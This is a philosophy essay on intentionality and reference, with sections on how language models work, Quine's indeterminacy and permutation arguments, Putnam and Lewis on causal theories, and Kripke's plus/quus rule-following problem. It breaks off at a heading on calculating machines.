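# Inferential Role, Causal Links and Determinate Reference, with Their Consequences for Language Models

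## Content, reference and how language models learn

Words and thoughts can be about things. The name "Barack Obama" is about one particular man, and a belief that the kettle is hot is about a kettle. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a term Franz Brentano reintroduced to philosophy in 1874, and they still disagree about where it comes from. Some trace it to the part a word or thought plays in reasoning, others to causal links with the world. W. V. Quine and Saul Kripke argued that facts of these kinds don't settle what a word refers to or means. The dispute now also applies to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce fluent sentences about kettles after learning largely from text.

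### Content and reference

Suppose someone looks at an animal and says, "That is a rabbit." Philosophers call what the speaker said, that the animal is a rabbit, the *content* of the sentence. Content can be true or false, unlike the animal the sentence is about. *Reference* is the relation between an expression and the thing, kind or property it is about. Here "that" refers to the animal and "rabbit" to a kind, and the sentence is true if the animal belongs to that kind. Formal theories often treat the reference of a predicate such as "is a rabbit" as a function that returns "true" for rabbits and "false" for everything else.

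The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) uses an example of Quine's to show that two expressions can share a reference but differ in content. A cordate is any animal with a heart, and a renate is any animal with kidneys. If every animal with one also has the other, the two words apply to the same things. Yet "All cordates are cordates" is trivial, while "All cordates are renates" is a zoological claim on which a person might have no opinion. It seems impossible, however, for two expressions to share a content but differ in reference, because if two people believe exactly the same thing about the world, it can hardly be that one is right and the other wrong.

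The word "that" complicates matters because it would refer to a different animal on a different lawn. Competent speakers seem to follow some rule that leads from the situation to the referent, but the rule is hard to state. Pointing is not enough, because a finger aimed at a person is also aimed at the person's shirt and at the shirt's second button. The speaker's intention looks more promising, but it does not always match what the word refers to. In an example from the philosopher Marga Reimer, a woman goes back to a shared office for her keys, grabs her officemate's by mistake and says, "These are mine." She meant to refer to her own keys, but her word referred to the ones in her hand.

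Reference is *determinate* when an expression refers to one thing rather than to any of the rival candidates that fit the same facts. If the pointing gesture were the only relevant fact, "that" would not refer determinately to the rabbit on the lawn, because the gesture fits the rabbit's left ear just as well. Quine and Kripke pressed the question of whether the full set of facts is enough to make reference determinate.

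Content also differs from the physical state that carries it. Sound waves carry the content of the spoken sentence, ink can carry the same content on paper, and if the speaker believes what she says, some pattern of activity in her brain presumably carries it too. None of these carriers resembles a rabbit, and a complete physical description of any of them would leave out its content. The same marks can even carry unrelated contents, as with "gift", which means a present in English and poison in German.

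### What a theory of reference has to do

Saying what a word means is different from explaining why it means that. David Kaplan's example is the Pig Latin word "ohsnay". It means snow, and the explanation lies in the history and habits of the people who use Pig Latin. David Lewis warned that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Inferentialists and causal theorists both try to explain why words mean what they do. A few philosophers doubt that there is an explanation and treat facts about meaning as basic.

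The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of why a state has any content from the question of why it has one content rather than another. A philosopher can grant that the word "rabbit" has content and still deny that anything makes it refer determinately to rabbits. A further question is how an observer could find out what a state refers to. The observer may lack the evidence to answer it even if there is a fact to be discovered, but more evidence will not help if there is no such fact.

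Any adequate theory must also allow for error. Smoke in a forest means fire, in the sense that it is a reliable sign of fire, but smoke cannot be false. If there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire on that occasion. The sentence "Colleen has measles", by contrast, keeps its meaning when Colleen is well, and is then false. Beliefs are like the sentence in this respect, and a state that could never be wrong about rabbits would not be a belief about rabbits.

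Explaining how a thought can be mistaken is harder than it looks. The simple proposal that a state represents whatever causes it leaves no room for error. Suppose a walker sees a hare at dusk and thinks, "That is a rabbit." The thought should count as a mistake. But a hare caused it, so on this proposal it represents hares at dusk as well as rabbits. Its content becomes *rabbit or hare at dusk*, which makes it true. The same reasoning applies to every apparent mistake. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984, because the theory yields contents joined by "or" where it should yield simple ones. Explaining how error is possible is therefore closely connected to explaining how content becomes specific.

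The obvious repairs tend to violate a second requirement, that a theory meant to explain reference may not take reference for granted. It is circular to say that the thought represents only what causes it when the thinker identifies the animal correctly, because "correctly" means in accordance with what the thought represents. Appeals to intention face a similar difficulty. If "rabbit" refers to rabbits because speakers intend to talk about rabbits, we still have to explain why the intention is about rabbits. Such an account may still be correct for words, but it doesn't explain how thoughts can be about things.

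### Two answers

In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, the philosopher Robert Brandom (2018) holds that a sentence has content because of its inferential role, which consists of what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. In his example, "That's red" follows from "That's scarlet", entails "That's colored" and excludes "That's green". A parrot that reliably squawks "That's red" at red things grasps none of these relations. The inferences belong to a social practice in which speakers hold one another responsible for what they claim. Understanding a claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to make it, and what is incompatible with it.

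According to causal theories of content, thoughts about dogs are about dogs because of the role dogs play in causing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces recent work on these theories to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, who asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy rather than her identical twin, Trudy. The photograph is of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. Resemblance can't be the reason, since the twins look the same. The theories differ over which causes count. Some appeal to normal conditions, some to laws, and others to the function a state has acquired through evolution or learning.

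### How a language model works

A language model consists of layers of simple computing units. Numerical weights on the connections between units determine how strongly one affects another, and training adjusts those weights.

To process text, a program first cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example "the cat sat on the mat", which yields six tokens if each word counts as one. In practice, a token can also be part of a word, so "rabbit" may be one token or several.

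The network then turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers that one can picture as a point in a space with very many dimensions. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up close together, so "rabbit" is nearer to "hare" than to "mortgage". At first a token has the same vector wherever it occurs. As the vectors pass through the layers, an operation called attention revises each one by mixing in information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". Attention also gives "play" different vectors in "the children play" and "theatrical play".

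From the final vectors the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as a candidate for what comes next. After "the cat sat on the", a well-trained model gives "mat" a high probability. After a question about the capital of France, it does the same for "Paris". The program picks a token in accordance with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps. For three tokens,

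P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

where the bar means "given".

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes text, often trillions of words from websites, books and other sources, and predicts each token from those before it. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is near zero when P is close to one, and it grows as P falls. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten words, so almost any long sentence is new. The network therefore has to generalise from the sentences in its training text, which a table of word counts could not do.

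Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests with good responses, then use people's rankings of its answers to make it favour those that are helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Philosophers disagree about how much this later training matters. Schüle thinks it mainly controls a model's output and leaves the internal vectors much as they were, since earlier GPT models handled meaning about as well without it. Mollo and Millière hold that it can give internal states a new function, because it rewards answers for being factually accurate and not only probable. Schüle's evidence is about what the models could do, so it does not settle what function their internal states have, which on some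 causal theories determines the states' content.

The goal a system was trained on does not fully describe what the system does, and later training can add further goals, as it does for language models. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens only predicts tokens, and so cannot represent anything. Rejecting this inference removes one quick argument against representation in language models, but does not show that they represent anything.

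Many current models take in more than text. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use "LLM" (large language model) to cover networks that process images, computer code and commands to tools as well as language. A surrounding program, which they call a harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model calls and feeds back the results. Such a system can search the web, run code and revise its next step based on the results. When a camera supplies the image, a particular rabbit can affect the output through light and a lens. In a model trained only on text, the path from rabbits to the word "rabbit" runs through people who saw or heard of rabbits and wrote about them.

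### What in a language model might refer

Suppose a chatbot is shown a photograph and displays the words "That is a rabbit." The words on the screen, an act of speech by the model, and some pattern of activity inside the network might each be about the rabbit.

What a sentence means can differ from what a speaker means by it. Asked about the local weather, a resident of South Bend, Indiana, replies, "Well, South Bend is not exactly Hawaii." The sentence means that the two places are not identical, but the speaker means that South Bend's weather is worse. Philosophers also dispute whether words refer because speakers use them to refer, or whether speakers can use them that way because the words already refer (*Reference*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). A photocopier can produce a page on which the word "rabbit" refers to rabbits, but nobody supposes that the photocopier has made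 a claim about them. Whether a chatbot makes claims is contested. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that people reliably recognise when a question is being answered and should trust that judgement about language models too, while sceptics regard such talk as a projection of human traits onto software.

The word "rabbit" on the screen could refer to rabbits even if no pattern inside the network represents them, and an internal pattern could represent rabbits even if the model never asserts anything. How English speakers have used "rabbit" is evidence about what the displayed word refers to, while testing what an internal pattern represents involves altering it and recording the change in the model's output. Showing that the model itself has said something would also take an account of what assertion requires, such as an intention or a standing in a practice where others can hold the speaker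 to account.

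## Quine's argument that the evidence leaves reference open

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) argued that the way people use a word like "rabbit" leaves open what it refers to, even given everything they would say in every situation they could meet. He imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider has learned, with no interpreter, dictionary or related language to help. The linguist can observe only what the speakers say and do and what is happening around them. Quine thought the case revealing because a child learning a first language has only the same kinds of evidence.

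### Stimulus meaning

A rabbit runs past and a speaker says, "Gavagai." The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess, then tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations and noting whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. The linguist also has to guess which words mean yes and no. If the speakers answer "Evet" or "Yok", the linguist can repeat the speakers' own remarks back to them, and the word they usually answer with is probably "yes".

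Quine introduced the term *stimulus meaning* for what such tests measure. The affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, is the class of all stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it. A stimulation prompts assent only if there is some other stimulation after which the speaker would dissent, and then change to assent on receiving this one. Without that condition, irrelevant scenes would count, because a speaker who believes that somebody is away tracking a giraffe will assent to that sentence all day, whatever is in view. The negative stimulus meaning is the class of stimulations that would prompt dissent, and the stimulus meaning is the pair of classes.

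The stimulations are patterns of light reaching the eye over a short period, with equivalents for the other senses. Quine uses stimulations rather than rabbits because a good enough fake would prompt assent to "Gavagai?" as well as a real rabbit does, and a real rabbit in bad light might not. The definition covers how the speaker would respond even to stimulations they never receive, so stimulus meaning is a disposition, like the solubility of a sugar lump that never gets wet. "Gavagai" matches "Rabbit" if the same stimulations would prompt assent to both and the same stimulations would prompt dissent from both. Quine later stopped comparing stimulations across people, because people don't share nerve endings, and relied instead on the linguist's ability to imagine the scene from the speaker's position.

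### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

The linguist matches whole sentences, and can have good evidence for translating the one-word sentence "Gavagai" as roughly "There's a rabbit". That evidence doesn't settle what the *term* "gavagai" applies to. It might apply to rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit, or to rabbit stages, which are brief temporal slices of a rabbit's life. Quine also suggests the single scattered object that all rabbits together make up, and the abstract property of rabbithood. Wherever one of these is present, the others are too, so the same stimulations prompt assent whichever one the term applies to.

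Pointing can't distinguish whole rabbits from rabbit parts or rabbit stages, so the linguist might ask about sameness instead. Suppose he points to a rabbit's ear in the morning and to the same rabbit's foot in the afternoon, and asks, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The speaker assents. The linguist pointed to different parts and different stages, so "gavagai" seems to refer to whole rabbits.

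But the linguist asked the question in the speakers' language, and had to decide which of their constructions means "is the same as". If that construction means "is a stage of the same animal as", the speaker's answer fits talk of rabbit stages. If it means "belongs to the same animal as", the answer fits talk of rabbit parts. Counting raises the same problem. Speakers who report one gavagai when one rabbit is present seem not to be counting parts, since a rabbit has many, but the linguist can translate their word for "one" as "parts of one animal".

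Quine called the linguist's pairings of foreign words and constructions with English ones *analytical hypotheses*. He held that a translator can keep any of the rival translations of a word by adjusting enough of the other hypotheses, so that each complete scheme agrees with everything the speakers are disposed to say. He did not write out two complete schemes, and the rabbit example alone makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it.

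### Two kinds of indeterminacy

In the rabbit example, the linguist's translation of the sentence "Gavagai" stays the same while the reference of the term inside it changes. Quine called this the *inscrutability of reference*, and later said that "indeterminacy of reference" would have been a better name. The *indeterminacy of translation* is a stronger thesis about whole sentences, and a person can reject it while accepting the first. It holds that two translation manuals could both fit all the speakers' dispositions and yet give translations of the same sentence that no one would count as equivalent. Quine thought the two translations might even differ in truth value, so long as no stimulation would encourage assent to either. The likely cases are theoretical sentences, far from anything speakers can point at. He had no worked example from a real language, since that would take two independent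 translations from scratch.

Quine gave a real example of inscrutability in a later essay, "Ontological Relativity". Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, explain that the example is a Japanese counting phrase made up of a number word, a particle called a classifier, and a noun. On one reading, the noun applies to individual animals and the classifier belongs with the number word. On the other, the noun is more like "cattle", and the classifier is like "head of" in "five head of cattle". The whole phrase means the same on both readings. Abbott and Hauser object that grammatical evidence from elsewhere in Japanese groups the classifier with the number word, which favours the first reading if the meaning of a phrase depends on how its parts fit together. Evidence from the rest of a language can thus rule out a reading that fits a single phrase, but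 Quine's claim requires rival readings that fit all the evidence.

Both theses are meant to hold even when the linguist has all the behavioural evidence. Quine grants the linguist every disposition to speak, including those that nobody will ever test. The linguist's guess about the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" may be wrong, and further tests could show it. But with analytical hypotheses, Quine says, there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

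### The permutation argument

Quine's claim requires that there be rival assignments of reference, and a short proof shows that there are. In the example, the world contains three objects (a rabbit, a dog and a kettle), and the language has two names ("Flopsy" and "Rex") and two predicates ("is an animal" and "chases"). The dog chases the rabbit, and there is no other chasing.

Suppose we replace the rabbit with the dog, the dog with the kettle, and the kettle with the rabbit. This rearrangement is a *permutation*, meaning that it sends each object to exactly one object and no two objects to the same one. We then reassign each name to the replacement for its old referent, and change each predicate so that it applies to the replacements for the objects it used to apply to.

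| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Flopsy" | the rabbit | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the kettle |
| "is an animal" | the rabbit and the dog | the dog and the kettle |
| "chases" | the pair (dog, rabbit) | the pair (kettle, dog) |

"Rex chases Flopsy" was true because "chases" applied to the dog and the rabbit, in that order. It is still true, because "chases" now applies to the kettle and the dog. This doesn't mean that the kettle chases the dog, since the word no longer stands for chasing. "Flopsy chases Rex" was false and still is. "Something is not an animal" was true because of the kettle, and is now true because of the rabbit.

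The same holds for every sentence of the language. Write I(a) for what an expression *a* stands for on the ordinary interpretation, J(a) for what it stands for on the permuted one, and π for the permutation. Then J(a) = π(I(a)) for each name, and J(F) is the set of replacements for the things in I(F). With ∈ for "is a member of" and ⇔ for "exactly when",

"*a* is F" is true on J ⇔ π(I(a)) ∈ {π(x) : x ∈ I(F)} ⇔ I(a) ∈ I(F) ⇔ "*a* is F" is true on I.

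The middle step works because π never replaces two different objects with the same one, so the replacement for I(a) can be among the replacements for the F things only if I(a) was an F thing. The same reasoning applies to "chases", with pairs in place of single objects, and to "Flopsy is Rex", since two names share a referent after the swap exactly when they shared one before.

Longer sentences also keep their truth values. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and", "or" or "if" depends only on the truth values of its parts, which are the same on I and J. An object satisfies "is F" on I exactly when its replacement satisfies "is F" on J. Every object is the replacement for some object, so "everything is F" is true on I exactly when it is true on J. Repeating these steps covers sentences of any length.

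Choosing J over I also leaves logical validity unchanged, because validity already depends on all interpretations. An inference is logically valid if no interpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false.

Three objects have six permutations, one of which leaves everything in place, so the ordinary interpretation of this little language has five alternatives. With ten objects, 3,628,799 permutations move something. Quine used the same device, which he called a *proxy function*, and Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls it Quine's favourite argument for inscrutability. One of Quine's examples replaces each physical body with the whole cosmos minus that body, so that a cat's name refers to everything except the cat.

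A translator who prefers rabbit parts has to reinterpret "same" and the number words, because a rabbit has many parts. These rivals require no such change, because a permutation pairs objects one to one. Asking speakers about sameness therefore cannot rule out a permutation, however the linguist translates the question.

### Putnam's cats and cherries

A critic might object that the permuted interpretation works only because someone has matched it to the actual facts. Had the dog stayed asleep, "Rex chases Flopsy" would have been false, but nothing said so far makes it false on the permuted reading. Redoing the reassignment for every possible situation answers this objection. Hilary Putnam gave an example in 1981, which Abbott and Hauser retell. It reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" using two invented words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", which apply to different things in different circumstances.

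If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" applies to cherries and "mat\*" to trees. If a cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree, they apply to cats and mats. In any other situation, they apply to things that are never on one another, such as cherries and quarks. "A cat\* is on a mat\*" therefore has the same truth conditions as "A cat is on a mat", even though "cat\*" refers to cherries in a world like ours, where there are cats on mats and cherries on trees.

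Many good inferences, such as "A is east of B, so B is west of A", depend on what their words mean rather than on logical form. Philosophers call these *material inferences*. Such an inference is safe if no possible situation makes the premise true and the conclusion false. The method can be extended to a whole language without changing any sentence's truth value in any possible situation, so safe inferences stay safe. Sentences that excluded one another, such as "That's red" and "That's green" said of the same surface, still do.

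Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, aimed a related argument at realists who hold that even an ideal theory of the world might be false. He imagined a theory that meets every standard scientists could set and predicts every measurement correctly. Results in mathematical logic show that such a theory has many *models*, which are interpretations that make all its sentences true. If an interpretation only has to meet those standards and fit the measurements to count as intended, then the ideal theory is true on every intended interpretation, and it is hard to see what saying it might be false could mean. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, compares this reasoning to that of a theorist who dismisses a counterexample because he intended his words to have none.

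### Causation as "just more theory"

The natural reply is that cats played a part in how people came to use the word "cat", and cherries did not. On a causal theory, "cat" therefore refers to cats, and the permuted interpretation is wrong.

Putnam answers that stating a causal theory of reference "is just adding more theory". If we add the sentence "A name refers to what causes people to use it" to the language, the permutation also reassigns "causes" and "refers". On the permuted interpretation, "Flopsy" still refers to the dog, and "causes" stands for some other relation that the dog bears to uses of "Flopsy". The causal theory is then true, and every other true sentence stays true. Putnam says the theory can exclude the unwanted interpretation only if "causes" is already "glued to one definite relation with metaphysical glue".

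Lewis replies that Putnam misunderstands the causal theorist's proposal. The theorist requires an interpretation to conform to the causal constraint, and an interpretation can make the theory of that constraint true without conforming to it. On the permuted interpretation, the sentence "Flopsy's name refers to what causes its use" may well be true. But the rabbit, not the dog, causes people to say "Flopsy", so the interpretation fails.

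Putnam's side can ask what Lewis's word "causes" refers to, and will ask the same of any answer he gives. Lewis concedes that nobody can win an argument under those rules, but points out that a person can lose a debate and still be right. He thinks the "just more theory" reply appeals to people who think that speakers make a theory of reference true by deciding on it. If speakers did, the constraint would be one more thing they say, open to reinterpretation like the rest.

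Lewis has the stronger argument in this exchange. If a causal relation between rabbits and a word helps determine what the word refers to, it does so whether or not anybody has a theory about it. Putnam's reply does refute the view that adding true sentences, including sentences about reference, can determine reference, but it does not show that causal relations cannot. The causal theorist still has to say which causal relation matters and show that it picks out one candidate.

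### Evans on how words combine

Gareth Evans (1975), in *Identity and Predication*, attacked the rabbit example itself by considering how a term like "gavagai" combines with other words. Suppose the speakers have a colour word that the linguist translates as "white", and that they dissent from "White gavagai?" when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. Their dissent makes sense if gavagais are rabbits, but if gavagais are undetached rabbit parts, they should assent, because the foot is a white rabbit part.

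A defender of the parts reading can retranslate the colour word as "part of a white animal". But suppose the speakers also have a word for feet, and assent to "White foot?" on seeing the same rabbit. That foot belongs to a brown animal, so here the colour word must mean "white". The defender now has to give the word one meaning beside "gavagai" and another beside "foot", with no reason for the difference except to save the parts reading. On the ordinary translation, the word means "white" in both places. Jerry Fodor later offered a similar reply.

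This is a good objection to reading "gavagai" as applying to rabbit parts, and it shows that Quine's claim about compensating adjustments leaves out real drawbacks. It is much weaker against permutations, because a permuted interpretation gives "white" a single assignment, the replacements for white things, and uses it in every combination. "White foot" applies to the replacements for white feet, and "white gavagai" to the replacements for white rabbits.

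The permuted scheme seems parasitic on ours only because we describe it in ordinary English. To find out what its version of "white" applies to, we first have to find the white things and then look up their replacements. Someone who began with the permuted vocabulary would need a similar extra step to describe our "white". To favor our scheme over the permuted one, one would have to hold, as Lewis does, that some properties are better candidates for reference than others whatever vocabulary we use.

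### Applying the argument to our own words

Quine states his example in English. If his argument also applies to English, the word "rabbit" does not determinately refer to rabbits, and "rabbit part" and "rabbit stage" have no determinate reference either. It is then unclear what the rival interpretations are, or even whether they differ, so it seems we can no longer state the argument.

Quine accepted that the argument also applies to our own language, since a permutation translates English into English just as well as it translates a foreign language. But we usually take our own language at face value, and then "rabbit" refers to rabbits, whatever they are. We can say what a foreign word refers to only relative to some manual that translates it into our language, a thesis Quine called *ontological relativity*. He had already expressed the same idea in *Word and Object*, where he says that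 studies of reference make sense only "when directed upon substantially our language, from within".

Taking English at face value lets Quine go on using the word "rabbit", but it doesn't supply a fact that makes the word refer to rabbits. "The word 'rabbit' refers to rabbits" is also true on the permuted interpretations, provided "refers" is reinterpreted along with the other words. Taking English at face value is a decision not to question what its words refer to, and Quine did not present it as a discovery about which interpretation is correct. *La inescrutabilidad de la referencia y su carácter restrictivo en la formulación* (González Hernández, 2024) describes how Donald Davidson accepted that reference is inscrutable but denied that this supports ontological relativity.

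A better answer to the charge of self-defeat is to start by supposing that English words do refer determinately. Then the ordinary and permuted interpretations of "Flopsy" are different, and we can say exactly how. The proof shows that they agree on the truth value of every sentence, so if reference is determinate, something other than those truth values makes it so. This reasoning doesn't require "rabbit" to be indeterminate. According to Abbott and Hauser, Quine apparently believed that reference simply is indeterminate, while Putnam found this unacceptable and took it to refute the form of realism that led to it.

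### Which facts are insufficient

The proof covers the truth value of every sentence in every possible situation, every logical and material inference between sentences, and every exclusion of one sentence by another. It also covers speakers' dispositions to assent to or dissent from a whole sentence under a given stimulation, since reassigning referents does not change the speakers. All these facts are compatible with "Flopsy" referring to the rabbit and also with its referring to the dog.

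To conclude that no fact settles reference, Quine also needs the premise that meaning depends only on speakers' dispositions to respond to situations others can observe. He argues for this premise on the grounds that people learn language entirely from public cues. But people could learn a word from public cues and still bring something of their own to it. Quine notes that linguists expect a short word to apply to a conspicuous whole, and he warns against mistaking this rule of practice for a law about speech. Yet if people do perceive whole bodies before their parts, the linguists' expectation reflects a fact about the speakers as well as a habit of translation.

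He also considers whether a bilingual person's brain might contain a unique correct pairing of sentences. He answers that another bilingual could have a different pairing in the nerves and yet speak each language just as the first does. This shows that speech dispositions do not determine what is in the nerves, but it leaves open whether what is in the nerves bears on reference.

Causal links between particular things and particular words are also outside the set. They would count heavily against cherries as the referent of "cat", because cherries don't prompt people to say it. They count less against Quine's original rivals, because whenever light from a rabbit causes someone to say "rabbit", it comes from the part of the rabbit facing the speaker, during one brief stage of the rabbit's life.

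## Kripke's argument that use and dispositions do not fix a rule

Quine allowed his linguist only evidence of what people say and do in public. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke set out an argument that drops this restriction. He found the argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and had an imaginary sceptic present it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke endorsed neither the argument nor the solution he described, but was presenting Wittgenstein's reasoning as it had struck him.

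### Plus and quus

Suppose Jones has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Everyone has some limit of this kind, and Kripke chose a low one to keep the example simple. Asked for 68 + 57, Jones says 125. The sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because in the past she used "+" for a different function, *quus*. With ⊕ for quus,

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
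x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125 but disputes which function Jones's "+" stood for. All her past answers are correct on either reading. Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about Jones makes it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is.

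The sceptic starts by questioning what "+" meant in the past, because he and the person he is challenging need a shared language in which to argue. But if nothing made "+" mean plus then, nothing makes it mean plus now. The argument also applies outside arithmetic. "Rabbit" might apply to rabbits until the year 2100 and to hares after that, and this would fit everything people have said with the word so far.

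A good answer to the sceptic has to pick out plus rather than quus, and show why Jones should now say 125 if she still means the same thing by "+".

### How the argument differs from Quine's

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke as placing "no behaviorist limitations" on the facts Jones may use. She can appeal to her memories, her feelings and the state of her brain, and the sceptic assumes that she remembers everything perfectly. Pointing out that Quine ignored what goes on inside speakers therefore does not answer Kripke.

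In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) concludes that the problem is whether any fact makes "+" mean plus, not how we could know that fact. If Jones could see every fact about her behaviour, mind and body and still found nothing that made "+" mean plus, the reason could not be that the fact was hidden from her. This reasoning holds only if the sceptic has considered every kind of fact that could fix the meaning, and one might have been overlooked.

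The rival interpretations also differ in how they affect truth values. A permutation changes what words refer to but leaves every sentence's truth value the same. Reading "+" as quus changes some truth values, since "68 + 57 = 125" is true if "+" means plus and false if it means quus. A fact that settled the truth value of every sentence of arithmetic would therefore rule out quus but not the permutations. The permutation argument starts from fixed truth conditions for whole sentences, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks what fixes them for sentences nobody has considered yet.

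### Instructions, experience and simplicity

Jones will probably object that she learned a rule rather than guessing the function from examples. She might say that to add two numbers, you count out a heap of marbles for each, push the heaps together and count the result.

The sceptic asks what Jones meant by "count". Perhaps she meant *quount*. Quounting gives the same answer as counting, unless the heap was made by joining two heaps and at least one of them had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Jones has never joined a heap that large to another, so her past counting fits both readings. If she explains "count" with a further rule, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too.

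Jones may have told herself that x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 for every x and y, but this general law does not by itself rule out quus. If "every" covers all numbers, quus breaks the law, since 30 ⊕ 31 is 61 while (30 ⊕ 30) ⊕ 1 is 60 ⊕ 1, which is 5. But her past use of "every" is as limited as her past use of "+", so it does not establish that "every" covers numbers beyond those she has dealt with.

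Even if meaning plus felt a certain way and Jones could recognise the feeling, it would not determine what she should answer to 68 + 57, any more than a headache would. A mental picture of two heaps coming together is more informative, but she could apply it in more than one way. Treating the meaning of "+" as an abstract object that settles every sum in advance doesn't help either, because something about Jones would still have to connect her with that object and not with the one for quus.

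Plus is also the simpler function, but Kripke replies that simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact for the hypotheses to be about, and the sceptic denies that there is one. Besides, Jones does not compare theories of her past behaviour to work out what she means. She seems to know it directly.

### Dispositions

According to the dispositional theory, to mean plus by "+" is to be disposed to answer with the sum. Jones had never been asked for 68 + 57 before today, but she would have answered "125" if she had been.

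This theory rules out the original quus, so the sceptic changes the example. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The new quus agrees with plus for all numbers small enough that she is disposed to add them, and yields 5 for the rest. Her dispositions therefore fit the new quus as well as they fit plus.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so she says that 19 + 19 is 28. As in the disjunction problem, if she means whatever function her answers follow, then 28 is correct for that function and she has made no mistake.

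Both objections apply to causal theories of content. Boghossian points out that on these theories, too, a speaker's word "horse" expresses whatever property the speaker is disposed to apply it to. But speakers cannot be disposed to apply the word to horses too far away ever to affect them, and they are disposed to apply it by mistake to some cows they see on dark nights.

### Idealised dispositions

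Kripke argues that we can't repair the dispositional account in the natural way, by asking what Jones would say under ideal conditions, with a longer life and a bigger brain, because we have no idea what she would say. The extra brain matter might drive her mad, or make her follow a rule like quus. We could stipulate that the changes would let her carry out her intentions about large numbers, but we are trying to explain what she intends.

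Jerry Fodor thought Kripke demanded too much knowledge of what would happen under idealised conditions. Nobody knows everything that would be true if molecules behaved as the ideal gas law supposes, yet we know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure. Boghossian accepts that this defeats Kripke's objection that we don't know enough, but notes that not every idealisation reveals a real disposition. For example, tortoises aren't fast just because one would overtake a hare if it had enough help.

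Simon Blackburn compared Jones to a glass, which is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay on the way there. Boghossian replied in a later paper, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), that the glass can be the same glass on Alpha Centauri. Jones, by contrast, would need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but nobody concludes from this that she could be world champion.

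Blackburn also suggested looking at the procedures Jones uses. This is a better idea because column addition needs only a small table of single-digit sums and a habit of carrying, and she can repeat the steps for numbers of any length. But she will repeat them only a limited number of times. Anyone who says that her procedure has no upper limit, rather than stopping after a billion columns, is assuming that she is following one rule and not another.

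Jared Warren's 2020 proposal deals mainly with error. He holds that Jones means plus if, in normal situations, she is stably disposed to give the sum. A situation is normal when nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, is interfering with her thinking. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of wrong answers to right ones tends towards zero as she does more problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jones could have this disposition while meaning some function like quus and getting the answers wrong. That objection doesn't seem too quick to me, given what Warren is claiming.

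Warren wants to explain meaning without mentioning it, so he has to say why the sum is the correct answer for Jones and not merely her usual one. The difficulty is that Smith forgets to carry even when she is sober and rested, so his account implies that she should say 28.

Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections work only against theories that tie each word to a single disposition. If all of Smith's dispositions count, we have a reason to call her answer of 28 to 19 + 19 a mistake, because she would withdraw it after counting two heaps of 19 marbles and finding 38. This improves on the simple theory, but all of a person's dispositions together are still finite, so very large numbers remain a problem.

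Lewis thought his ranking of better and worse candidates for reference helps close this gap. Quus ranks below plus "by a disjunction", since its definition needs an "otherwise" clause. On Lewis's view, the ranking is part of what makes it true that Jones means plus, so she doesn't have to compare hypotheses. Boghossian doubts that one ranking could cover both physical properties, such as electric charge, and mathematical functions.

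### Calculating machines

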